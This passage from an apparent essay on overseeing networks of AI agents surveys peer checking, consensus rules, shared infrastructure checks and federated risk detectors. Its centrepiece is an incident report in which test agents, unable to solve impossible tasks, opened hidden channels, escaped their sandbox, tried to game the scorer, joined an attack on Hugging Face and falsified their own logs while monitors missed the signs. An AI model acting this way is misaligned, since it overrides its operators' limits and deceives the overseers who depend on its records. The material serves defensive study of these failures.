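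Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with much higher average scores than those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which in turn did better than those based on GPT-4o. The researchers then let donors spend some of their own resources to reduce a partner's. Claude's scores rose further, but the other two models did not benefit. Since all three had the same information and power to punish, the rules alone can't explain the difference. Results also varied between runs of the same model, and all three models are now old.

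The reasoning models that Guzman Piedrahita et al. and Li and Shirado found less cooperative may simply be better at recognizing that punishing others lowers the punisher's own payoff, which is the second-order problem. If so, more capable agents would have a greater need than older ones for explicit rewards for checking one another.

Peer review has done better in tasks where the agents share a goal. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang and colleagues (2025) made some agents in small teams unreliable by rewriting their instructions or inserting errors into their messages. The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems and translating. Performance fell by 5.5% in teams where one agent instructed two others that also talked to each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures.

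The researchers then tried either letting every agent challenge the messages it received or adding an agent whose only task was to review and correct messages. At best, these remedies recovered 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors, so an operator shouldn't expect that rate in general. The faulty agents also did not try to persuade their reviewers.

Peer discussion also does not necessarily work better than central review. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, teams whose agents debated one another amplified errors more than teams with an orchestrator. None of these experiments gave the agents a private incentive to hide a peer's mistake, which agents working for the same supplier might have.

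### Agreement among unreliable peers

Even diligent agents have to decide what to do when their peers contradict one another. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a simple rule for agents that need to agree on a number, such as an estimated delivery time. Each agent repeatedly does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' numbers and compares them with its own.
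2. It discards the F highest of those above its own number and the F lowest of those below it. If there are fewer than F on one side, it discards all of them.
3. It takes a weighted average of its own number and those that remain.

F is the number of faulty neighbours the agent should be able to withstand. Suppose H estimates five days and its workers report 4, 5, 6, 7 and 50. With F = 1, H discards 4 and 50. It then averages the remaining reports with its own estimate, weighting them equally, and gets 5.75 days. If it had kept every report, it would have got 12.8. H doesn't need to know which worker is faulty. It may discard an honest report, as it probably did with the 4, but a single faulty worker can't pull its estimate far from the other reports.

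The drawback is that agents also ignore honest peers, so the network needs enough links for accurate information to spread. LeBlanc and colleagues express this requirement as robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group.

If no agent has more than F faulty neighbours, (2F + 1)-robustness guarantees that the honest agents will agree on a number within the range of their own starting values. Roughly, this is enough because F of an agent's outside neighbours may be faulty and the agent may discard another F, which still leaves one honest value to draw it towards the rest. Less is enough in some networks, but every network needs at least (F + 1)-robustness. To tolerate one faulty agent, 3-robustness is therefore enough and 2-robustness is the minimum.

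The nine-agent network isn't 2-robust, so it doesn't meet even the minimum requirement. Suppose one group is H and its five workers, and the other is X, Y and Z. The only link between the groups is between W5 and X, so neither group contains an agent with two outside neighbours.

This causes trouble even if every agent is honest. Suppose everyone on the company's side starts with an estimate of two days and everyone on the supplier's side with ten. W5 receives only one number above its own, from X, and discards it. X likewise discards W5's number, so the two sides never agree, however long they talk. W1 to W4 each hear only from H and discard H's number whenever it differs from their own, so the rule that protects them from a bad orchestrator also makes them ignore a good one.

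More links would help. A complete mesh of nine agents is 5-robust, which satisfies the condition for F = 2, but needs 36 links. For F = 1, the company could start with a complete mesh of five agents, which has ten links and is 3-robust. Adding the other four agents with three links each preserves that robustness and brings the total to 22 links. That is more than twice the present nine, and false claims could spread by more routes if some agents don't follow the rule.

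The guarantee covers only agreement, so if all the honest agents start with the same mistake, they will keep it. The rule also requires numbers. Agents could use it for estimates, risk ratings or scores for a piece of work, but not for five different paragraphs of advice, which have no obvious highest or lowest value.

### A few agents that others can trust

In *Improving Network Connectivity and Robustness Using Trusted Nodes With Application to Resilient Consensus*, Abbas, Laszka and Koutsoukos (2018) avoid the extra links by assuming that a small number of agents always work correctly because the operator has protected them especially well. Other agents never discard what a trusted neighbour sends. In the robustness test, one trusted neighbour outside the group can therefore take the place of r ordinary ones. With enough trusted agents in the right positions, any network can reach any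 desired level of robustness without new links.

The nine-agent network needs three trusted agents: H, W5 and X. Every other agent is a neighbour of at least one of them. W1 to W4 now listen to H, while Y and Z listen to X. The three also form an unbroken path across the network, with W5 connecting the two sides. Two trusted agents would not be enough. H has to be one of them, because W1 and W2 have no other neighbour, and whichever agent the operator chooses as the second, some pair of groups still fails the test for 2-robustness.

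So the company would have to protect the hub and the route to the supplier, much as an operator would if it placed monitors at the most central agents. Peer checking would then still require trust in particular agents. X also belongs to the supplier, which may call it secure without letting the company verify this. If F is high, the other six agents may ignore everyone except the trusted three. Their agreement would then reflect little more than obedience to those three, and an error by H would reach four workers that have no second source.

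### Hotlines for agents

W1 also has nobody to tell if H itself misbehaves. A reporting channel outside the network would solve that problem. In September 2026, Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* described two new hotlines, launched after a series of incidents, that let agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, runs one such hotline. On his profile on a discussion forum, he invites AIs to contact him through the hotline and asks people to use ordinary messages instead. The profile also lists public encryption keys, which let a sender encrypt a report so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Greenblatt has published the keys in several places and warns readers not to trust them if the copies differ. An agent can compare the copies to check that it is writing to the real hotline. But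 Greenblatt can't use the keys to identify who is writing to him, because anyone can encrypt a message with a public key.

The service, called AI Contact Hotline, accepts reports from agents with very limited network access. According to Multiplayer.it, an Italian technology and games site, an agent can send its report as data or write it into the web address it requests. The second method works even if the agent can only open web pages. This method could also carry passwords or customer data out of an isolated environment, so a cautious operator might block it, and the hotline with it. Encryption would also prevent the operator from reading what the agent had sent.

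The other service, AI Agent Hotline, is for agents with fuller internet access, which can send a report with one command. Developers can copy instructions from its website into their agents' prompts. According to *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute, the instructions tell agents to immediately report any credible signs of unauthorised access, security breaches or misuse of login details. This is a practical answer to the second-order problem, because reporting takes the agent almost no effort and the developer has made it part of the agent's task.

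There is little evidence yet of how agents use the hotlines. Heute, drawing on the technology magazine t3n, counts three reports from agents. Two were about an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one was about an incident that was not yet public. If the Hugging Face reports concerned the attack of July 2026, they came too late to serve as a warning. The third could be more valuable, but three reports are too few to show how often agents notice misconduct or how often they are wrong.

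Agents also write to people who never set up a hotline. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier, a well-known security expert, reproduces two emails that he calls "vaguely coherent". One sender said it was a Claude agent that had been ordered to turn $4.75 in a digital wallet into $10 within 24 hours. Schneier suspects that the models' training data present him as someone to contact about such problems. A dedicated hotline would at least direct these messages to someone who has agreed to read them.

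Multiplayer.it warns that an agent may misunderstand what it sees and that others may manipulate its reports. An attacker could, for example, hide a false story about W5 in an email that W1 reads. W1 would then report W5 in good faith. If the company disconnected every agent named in a report, the attacker could cut it off from its supplier with one email. A person could also pose as an agent and write to the hotline directly.

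Reports should therefore trigger an investigation, not a penalty. *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a public list of incidents kept by the security vendor Enkrypt AI, requires each entry to have a source that the company can retrieve and a sentence in that source that confirms what happened. Enkrypt AI sets aside incidents it can't verify and doesn't count them. It also distinguishes incidents with real victims from demonstrations by researchers. Hotlines could borrow the sourcing rule. A report about W5 would then need to cite a message or action that the investigator can find in a log that neither W1 nor W5 can edit.

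### Peers with the same model

The main objection to peer checking is that agents built on the same model may share its errors or side with one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that met on an unsanctioned message board, 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

Defenders of peer checking can reply that the operator should mix models, so that each agent's reviewer comes from a different developer. In the nine-agent network, the supplier's agents might already run on a different model from the company's, which would make X a better reviewer of W5's work than W1. Mixing makes some reviews worse if the second-best model is a much weaker reviewer, and models from different developers may still have learned the same mistakes from similar data. Using different models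 also doesn't remove a common interest, since Y might cover for X because both work for the supplier.

Verification addresses some of the problems that mixing does not. If a reviewer has to cite the record that supports its verdict, another agent or a person can check a sample of verdicts, including approvals. Checking only accusations would expose false reports but miss a reviewer that stays silent to protect a peer.

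## The view that checks belong in the shared environment

Peer review fails if agents side with one another, and placing monitors on hubs or channels requires some knowledge of which agents are linked. An operator can avoid both problems by placing checks in the services that every agent must use: the system that issues identities, tool permissions, the message gateway, shared storage, the exit to the internet, and payment. For example, even an agent working with a partner that nobody monitors needs the company's payment service to spend the company's money.

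In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use "agent infrastructure" to mean systems and protocols outside the agents that shape how they deal with others. They compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras, which improve road safety by changing the road rather than by training drivers.

### One payment through six layers

Suppose that in the nine-agent network, the supplier's agent X asks W5 to send a $4,000 deposit on some parts to a new bank account. W5 looks up the order in shared storage and calls the payment tool, which contacts the bank.

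| Layer | Information available | Example of a reason to refuse | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent is acting and who runs it | The agent's credentials have expired | Agent and time |
| Message gateway | Sender, receiver and text | The text contains a known attack | The message |
| Shared storage | Files that W5 opens or changes | W5 may read supplier records but not edit them | Each version and its author |
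| Tool permissions | The tool and the values W5 enters | The amount exceeds W5's limit of $5,000 | The call and the decision |
| Network exit | Destination and volume of data | The address isn't on the approved list | Each connection |
| Payment | Amount, payee and earlier payments | The company has never paid this account | The transaction and who approved it |

The request passes the first five layers. X's credentials are valid, its message contains no known attack, W5 only needs to read the order, the amount is below the limit, and the bank's address is on the list. Because the account is new, the payment service can still hold the money until an employee has phoned the supplier. This rule does not require anyone to judge whether X is honest.

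Now suppose X falsely claims to have shipped the parts and asks for the final payment to the usual account. All six layers would let the payment through, because checks of this kind can establish that an agent is allowed to send a message but not that the message is true. None of the layers has any information about whether a lorry left the supplier's yard. The company could demand a tracking number from the carrier, but it would then depend on the carrier's records.

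Permissions also miss harm that arises only when many permitted actions combine. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) cites experiments in which simple pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Agents based on language models did the same. Each sale would pass every check in the table.

This approach has the advantage of needing no map of the network, whereas an operator who monitors channels has to know which are in use. The payment rule applies whether the request reaches W5 directly or goes through Y, H and W2, and the gateway covers a new link between X and W3 as soon as the two start writing to each other. But the operator needs a complete list of services and has to close every way around them. Shared storage is easy to overlook, but agents can leave messages there for one another, as they did on the message board described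 in Baronchelli's earlier post *AI: the swarm is here*.

Investigators need to match entries across the six separate logs, so each entry should carry the agent's ID. Chan and colleagues want each ID to refer to one running copy of an agent, since two copies of the same model can have different users, tools and histories. An ID could also link subagents to the agent that created them, which matters if H splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. Today's login tokens usually cover only one service, and internet addresses can change or belong to several users.

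### Isolation

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, argue that many failures of agents have the same cause, a loss of separation at a boundary. Their survey distinguishes five boundaries:

- **User and agent:** a user's text should remain a request and not override the operator's instructions.
- **Agent and tool:** an agent should treat what a tool returns as information, not as an order.
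- **Agent and execution:** a check should be able to stop a decision before it becomes an action.
- **Agent and agent:** a peer's message should be a contribution to the work, not a command.
- **System and environment:** outside content and data should enter the system only under control.

Jing and colleagues classify each failure by the boundary where separation first breaks down, because the damage often spreads from there. If W1 reads a web page with a hidden instruction and obeys it, separation first breaks down between agent and tool. W1 may then pass the instruction to H, which may pay an invoice because of it. Telling W1 to ignore instructions on web pages works only if W1 complies. It's safer to give W1 no access to payments and to have the payment service reject any request that cites a web page as its authority.

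Shared memory needs particular care because a poisoned note can do harm long after an attacker wrote it. If all six of the company's agents read the same notes, a false note from W1 can reach the other five. If W1 and W2 instead share a folder that only H can also read, the note reaches two. H might still repeat the claim to the rest, and W3 no longer benefits from W1's genuine findings. Jing and colleagues suggest that separating memory and privileges may be a more lasting defence than filtering prompts, but they base this judgement on the literature and didn't measure how much harm isolation prevents.

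### Stopping and undoing actions

A digital service can give AI agents a separate way to connect, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. It could be a special interface or a separate block of internet addresses. If a worm (a message that makes each agent that reads it pass it on) starts to spread, the service can close the agent channel while people keep using the service as usual.

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically closes the entrance when some measure passes a limit. Its main advantage is speed. If the number of infected agents doubles every minute, one infected agent becomes 32 after five minutes and 1,024 after ten. An automatic stop at five minutes would spare nearly a thousand agents that would be infected if an engineer took ten minutes to close the entrance.

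Circuit breakers are also useful when nobody is attacking. Baronchelli recounts how, in 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology book cost $23,698,655.93. A limit on daily price rises would have stopped this early, even if nobody knew which programs were following which. But a limit low enough to catch every such spiral would also halt some legitimate trade, for example when a product suddenly becomes scarce.

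A sudden stop can leave work half done. For example, W5 may have paid for the parts but not yet booked their transport. Chan and colleagues therefore propose rollbacks, which undo or void an agent's actions, as banks already do with fraudulent payments. Rollbacks cannot undo a physical injury, and easy reversals give developers and users less reason to prevent mistakes. Insurance could restore some of that incentive, for instance by making the company pay the first $500 of every reversed payment.

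Some of this infrastructure helps an operator even if no other firm adopts it, including rollbacks and systems that let a person or a trusted program step in before an agent acts. An ID, however, is useful only if others recognise it.

### Rules that change the payoffs

The environment can also affect agents' incentives to cooperate. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) imagines a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and return with a full catch. The next day, more captains may ignore the warning. Bariach and Law call populations of agents "unruly swarms" when their interactions produce behaviour that we can't predict even if we align each agent, that is, make it act on human values. They want people to invest as seriously in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact as in the training of individual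 agents.

The parable assumes that captains copy those who earn more, which the Spanish students did not do. But a check can remove the gain from defecting whether or not agents copy each other. In the earlier example, an agent saves 1 by not testing its code. If the shared code store rejects untested code, neither agent can make that saving.

Alternatively, each agent could place a deposit with a third party and lose it if it skips the tests. If the third party always notices skipped tests, a deposit of more than 1 per partner makes testing the better choice. This minimum per partner doesn't depend on the number of neighbours, which fits the view that the rules agents work under matter more than their links.

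However, the third party has to know whether the agents ran the tests. Smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically, have the same limitation. Chan and colleagues point out that these contracts can't handle agreements about the physical world without a reliable digital source for the facts.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that agents trade in virtual "sandbox economies", where market mechanisms govern transactions alongside audits, reputation management and oversight. Tests of single agents would miss artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it first appeared in a group of less capable agents with complementary skills, a possibility they take seriously and call the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

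A sandbox can be impermeable or semi-permeable. X couldn't sell real parts in an impermeable sandbox, so the company in the example would need a semi-permeable one. That brings back the earlier problem, because somebody has to decide which transactions may cross the border and check the claims behind them.

### Networks that cross company borders

The company's gateway logs only H's five links and the one between W5 and X, out of nine in the network. The supplier's logs show four links, including the one between W5 and X. Suppose Y invents a delivery date and X passes it on in good faith. In the company's logs, the false date first appears in X's message. Tracing it to Y would take both sets of logs, but these also contain prices, customer data and internal plans that neither firm wants to reveal.

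*Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. Its system, FGLGuard, is a detector similar to G-Safeguard, which identifies risky agents from a graph of their conversations. Several organisations train it together by federated learning, in which each trains a copy of the model on its own data and a server combines the copies. The process has five steps.

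1. Each organisation turns its records into such graphs, and a language model labels each run as safe or unsafe.
2. The server sends out the current shared model, and each organisation trains its copy to minimise

   prediction error + (μ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².

Here θ is the copy's parameters, θ₀ is the shared model's parameters, and μ is 0.01. The second term keeps an organisation that has seen few attacks from moving too far from the others.
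3. The organisations return only their parameters, and the server averages them, giving each field of work the same total weight. If two retailers contribute 900 and 100 records and a hospital contributes 50, their weights are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5. The server repeats steps 2 and 3 for 40 rounds.
4. The organisations send risk scores and labels from a separate set of runs. The server picks the alarm threshold that catches the most unsafe runs while stopping at most a chosen share of harmless ones, usually 10%.
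5. During operation, FGLGuard gives each agent the highest risk score among that agent and those that send it messages. If W5's own score is below the threshold but X's is above it, W5's answer still raises an alarm. The agent then gets one chance to rewrite the answer, and the system withholds it if the new version also scores too high.

The researchers simulated four organisations. The main data consisted of 2,000 runs of Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of risky tasks, by teams of four agents. They also used 568 records from R-Judge and runs of AgentDojo, where hidden instructions try to hijack an agent. The table shows the AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5:

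| Detector | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard as published | 0.512 | 0.630 | 0.605 |
| Each organisation trains alone | 0.666 | 0.762 | 0.584 |
| G-Safeguard retrained on pooled data | 0.695 | 0.810 | 0.676 |
| FGLGuard | 0.726 | 0.895 | 0.680 |

G-Safeguard was hardly better than chance on Agent-SafetyBench until the researchers retrained it on similar runs, so an operator can't rely on a detector trained elsewhere without retraining it. Organisations did better on all three datasets when they trained a detector together than when they trained alone. FGLGuard outperformed the pooled version, but it also represents agents differently, so its lead doesn't show that keeping data apart improves detection. In a fairer comparison, with four kinds of data from different operators, federated training came within 0.03 of training on the pooled data.

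In live tests on AgentDojo, FGLGuard reduced the success rate of attacks from 40.1% to 23.0%. When nobody attacked them, agents completed 65.0% of tasks with FGLGuard and 57.5% without it, but the live tests used only one random seed, so that gain may be due to chance.

An AUROC of 0.726 is still modest. It fell to 0.550 with three agents instead of four, and was 0.578 when half of the organisations had no unsafe runs. The Agent-SafetyBench labels are also uncertain. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 check them, agreement was only 0.38 to 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers acknowledge that they only simulated the federation and that each deployment needs its own threshold. A 10% limit on false alarms would allow up to 1,000 interruptions per 10,000 harmless runs.

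Keeping the logs within each organisation doesn't guarantee privacy, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model's updates. A dishonest participant could also send updates that train the shared detector to ignore that participant's attacks. FGLGuard would not find the source of Y's false delivery date, because it scores each organisation's runs separately.

### Sharing incidents and agreeing on standards

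Companies also need to tell one another what went wrong, because the firm that runs an agent often can't observe the harm the agent does elsewhere. If X sends W5 malicious code, the supplier may see only an ordinary message in its log. Reports from those who dealt with an agent are especially useful when it runs on its owner's computer, where no outside provider can monitor it.

Chan and colleagues describe three parts of a reporting system: tools for collecting and filing reports, a way to filter out worthless ones, and a way to analyse and respond to the rest. In 2025 they found that existing programmes collected reports only from people, and that nothing committed governments or industry to respond. The hotlines of September 2026 address the first gap but not the second.

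If the company reported X's message with its time, X's ID and the malicious code, the supplier could search its logs, and the supplier's other customers could block the code. Firms may hesitate to report because doing so can damage their reputation. Aviation reduces this problem with confidential reporting, which helps an industry learn from its mistakes. Holding someone responsible is a different aim, which Chan and colleagues expect to require some government intervention.

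Firms can share reports only if they use compatible IDs and formats. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists developing and standardising agent protocols among the key challenges, and describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature. It sets research priorities, so it gives operators no technical requirements.

Existing rules and protocols cover parts of the problem. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID could form part of this notice, but the duty doesn't cover interactions between two agents, such as W5 and X. Google's A2A protocol gives agents from different companies a common way to communicate, but firms that use it can still disagree about who is liable for a false message. AWS's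 guidance on coordination anomalies describes what customers should record in systems they run themselves.

### Power, privacy and cost

The operator of a shared gateway can shut out competitors or favour its own agents. Chan and colleagues give the example of an advertising-funded business designing a protocol that makes it hard for agents to block adverts. Baronchelli thinks it more likely that a few platforms will each control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would divide the powers among different institutions, as markets do. In X's case, one body could issue its credentials, another could process its payments, and a third could hear its appeal if the gateway blocked it. Dividing the powers slows urgent decisions, so the gateway might need the right to suspend X immediately, with a quick review afterwards.

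Identity checks threaten privacy, and a loss of anonymity can deter whistleblowers. But linking an agent to its owner does not require publishing the owner's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Logs of an agent's activity would still be a target, because attackers could use them to learn which websites the agent often visits and plant instructions there.

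*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without registering them all in advance or constantly exposing their identity. An investigator gives the suspicious agent a text containing a distinctive marker, called a canary, and the agent's provider searches its records for it. If nobody tries to remove the marker, unusual words are enough, and detection was near-perfect in tests. If the owner is evasive, the investigator puts the marker in the meaning of the text, so that it survives paraphrasing and filtering it out makes the agent worse at its task. The method requires a provider that keeps searchable records, and an agent running on its owner's computer may not have one.

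Checks also take time. Yu and colleagues' detector takes about 50 milliseconds per check, compared with about 2.2 seconds for one that uses a language model. If a task involves 200 actions and each goes through six checks, the faster method adds about one minute and the slower one about 44 minutes. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the resulting danger that agents with rigorous safety certificates will lose business to cheaper and faster ones without them.

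This changes if customers refuse to deal with uncertified agents, but then the certificate has to be reliable. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often carried out no checks. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because the sites with the most to hide had the most to gain from certification.

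### When a shared check fails

A fault in a shared service affects every agent that depends on it. Suppose each of the nine agents has its own check, which fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. At least one check then fails on about 8.6% of days, but all nine will practically never fail on the same day. A single shared check with the same 1% failure rate fails on fewer days, but each failure leaves all nine agents unprotected. In both cases, an average of 0.09 agents are unprotected per day. The shared check is worse if the harm grows faster than the number of unprotected agents, for example because an attacker who controls both sides of a deal can falsify both sets of records.

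A shared check can also cause trouble by making everyone react the same way. Baronchelli notes that a market with millions of participants can behave like one with a handful if they all think alike. If a gateway wrongly warned every customer about the supplier, all of them might cancel their orders within minutes, and the supplier could go out of business before anyone corrected the mistake.

Operators can limit these risks by testing each new rule on a few agents first and by keeping a second provider for essential services. They also have to decide in advance what happens when a check is unavailable. Letting W1 keep reading public web pages does little harm, but the payment service should hold W5's transfers until the check works again.

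## Does the operator know the real network?

Checks at hubs or on channels require a map of the network, unlike checks in the shared environment. The obvious map to use is the declared network. But if agents also influence one another by other routes, the operator may monitor the wrong agents or leave a route unchecked. The choice between the views therefore depends partly on how often, and by how much, the declared and actual networks differ.

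### The cost of one unseen link

Suppose that W1 and the supplier's agent Y in the nine-agent network have found a way to exchange messages through a channel that nobody configured, perhaps an online document both can edit. On the declared map, all 18 pairs with one agent from each firm connect through the link between W5 and X. With the hidden link, seven of those pairs still have their only shortest route through W5 and X, and seven now have it through W1 and Y. The other four (Z paired with H, W2, W3 and W4) have equally short routes through either link. If each of those four counts as half for each link, the total for the link between W5 and X falls from 18 to nine.

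| Agent | Pairs carried, declared network | Pairs carried, actual network |
|---|---|---|
| H | 22 | 19 |
| W5 | 15 | 6 |
| X | 12 | 4 |
| W1 | 0 | 6 |
| Y | 0 | 4 |

On the declared map, W1 and Y relay nothing between other agents, so an operator with a small budget would ignore them. In the real network, W1 relays for as many pairs of agents as W5 does. Another path also connects the two firms besides the link between W5 and X, so cutting that link in an emergency wouldn't separate them.

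Monitors on agents lose less coverage than a check on that one link. Monitors at H and W5 cover 33 pairs on the declared map but 30 in the actual network, because they no longer cover W1's routes to X, Y and Z. The monitor at H still reads W1's reports, but it can't identify which claims came from the supplier.

A space where every agent can read and write makes the operator's map less accurate than a single hidden link does. If all nine agents use it, every pair is one step apart, so the link between W5 and X is the shortest route only between those two.

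### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software weaknesses. The company intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, so the declared network had no links. But some agents found an unsanctioned channel, turned it into a message board and left their test environment. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The board could connect any two of the 1,200, or 719,400 possible pairs.

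Two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the events from the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day in August.

The board began when an agent concluded that it couldn't solve its task in the intended way and asked whether others had ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many of them had the same problem, because ExploitGym contains tasks that are impossible by mistake. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Per task, they came up about 47 times as often as the others.

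These agents were trying to get the automated scorer to accept solutions to impossible tasks. A trick that worked for one would probably work for all, so they shared a goal that no operator had given them. Much of what followed was therefore coordination. Wijk and colleagues classified roughly 70,000 messages, excluding files, by their wording. Of these, 53% shared information or ideas, 27% asked for something, and only 5% explicitly assigned, paused or otherwise organised work.

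Some agents also cooperated in the strict sense, by running experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the others information. These agents often had little to lose, because recruiters looked for ones that had nearly used up their computing budget or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. For example, an agent that thinks it has a 5% chance of passing gives up 0.05 expected passes if it runs an experiment that ends its run. If the result raises the chances of 700 others by 0.01 percentage points each, they gain 0.07 expected passes in total, so an agent that valued their success as much as its own would run the experiment.

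Not all agents were so generous. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment deleted its own version minutes before submitting its task because it judged the risk to itself too great. But Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents free-riding on others' work, and they found few explicit trades.

To learn why agents joined the attack, the investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as following an assignment, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could receive more than one label, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

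The agents also seem to have been influenced by what their peers were doing. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. This resembles conditional cooperation, except that the agents were helping one another to do harm.

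The incident fits the view that cooperation depends more on the agents than on the links between them. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration with other agents. OpenAI found that some models had learned during training to communicate over improvised channels, and that the training had rewarded this. Network reciprocity is an unlikely explanation, since the agents had no fixed neighbours and could all read the same board. Still, nobody has repeated the run with a model that lacks this training, and the agents could not have cooperated without a channel.

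### Did some agents become hubs?

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent with the same task and a larger budget joined the board. The founder gave it a file of findings, and the new agent began dividing up the work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that could be traced back to the new agent. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

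The busiest coordinator on July 9 sent about 20% of assignments that day but only about 5% by July 11, when other agents were organising the attack. An operator who identified it on the first day and monitored only that agent would have missed most of the organising two days later. No ranking of the declared network could have identified that agent in advance, because every agent had zero declared connections.

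All eleven agents that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators stopped by early July 12, and activity on the board then fell sharply. But many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Losing so many participants might have ended the attack even if the coordinators had continued, so its end does not show that a network collapses without its hubs.

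Conventions arose without a leader, as in the naming game. One agent set up a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea because the main board was getting crowded. Others copied the practice, and by July 13 the investigators counted about 19,500 mailbox messages. After some cases of mistaken identity, 19 agents began publishing encryption keys so others could verify who had written a message.

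The agents also developed ways to pause work and to object to a plan. When one agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset, it first asked the others for permission. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a riskier plan. These peer checks mostly served the group's own project. The transcripts contained only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and none of those agents did so.

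### What OpenAI's monitors detected

OpenAI had several chances to discover that its agents were communicating:

| Date | What staff or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | No immediate action reported |
| June 27 | Unusual network activity, which responders traced to agents with a message board | Let the test continue |
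| July 5 | An outage, then signs that agents had gained administrator access | Took the affected service offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual activity on internal systems | Stopped the tests and, on July 20, found the connection to Hugging Face |

The last alert came six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise in early July that the board existed or how significant the communication was.

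The monitors raised alarms, but the responders dealt with a service fault and overlooked the network the agents had formed. The rebuild on July 6 erased the old messages, but within a day of the restart, agents were leaving messages for one another again by a different method. Their model had trained while the earlier board existed, which may be why they knew to look for a new one. Closing a channel isn't enough if the agents have learned to find others.

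The incident also shows a limit of checks in the shared environment. The agents communicated through a shared service, where such a check would be placed. The service stored their messages, but storing them offers protection only if a monitor recognises them as messages and someone responds.

OpenAI now monitors agents' written reasoning more widely, and estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this estimate, so the estimate can't replace a miss rate measured on new cases.

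### What the investigators could not establish

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. Wijk and colleagues therefore did not study the boards that appeared in training in May, or the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13. They also did not examine how training produced the behaviour, or whether the same agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

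Even within those dates, the record has gaps. Agents also used other channels, including some outside OpenAI's systems, although these probably carried only a small share of the messages. At least 96 agents, about 7% of those in the transcripts, falsified parts of their own logs. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out more skilful falsification.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while drafting a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whatever transcript they were reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to protect its peers, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

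### Public networks of agents

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posts and replies are public, so researchers can directly count the kind of links that a company would have to reconstruct from private logs. Analyses of the site in February 2026 looked at its degree distribution (how many agents have few links and how many have very many) and its reciprocity (the share of links that run in both directions, as when W5 replies to X and X replies to W5). If a thousand agents reply to X and X answers none of them, X has a high degree but isn't in conversation with any of them.

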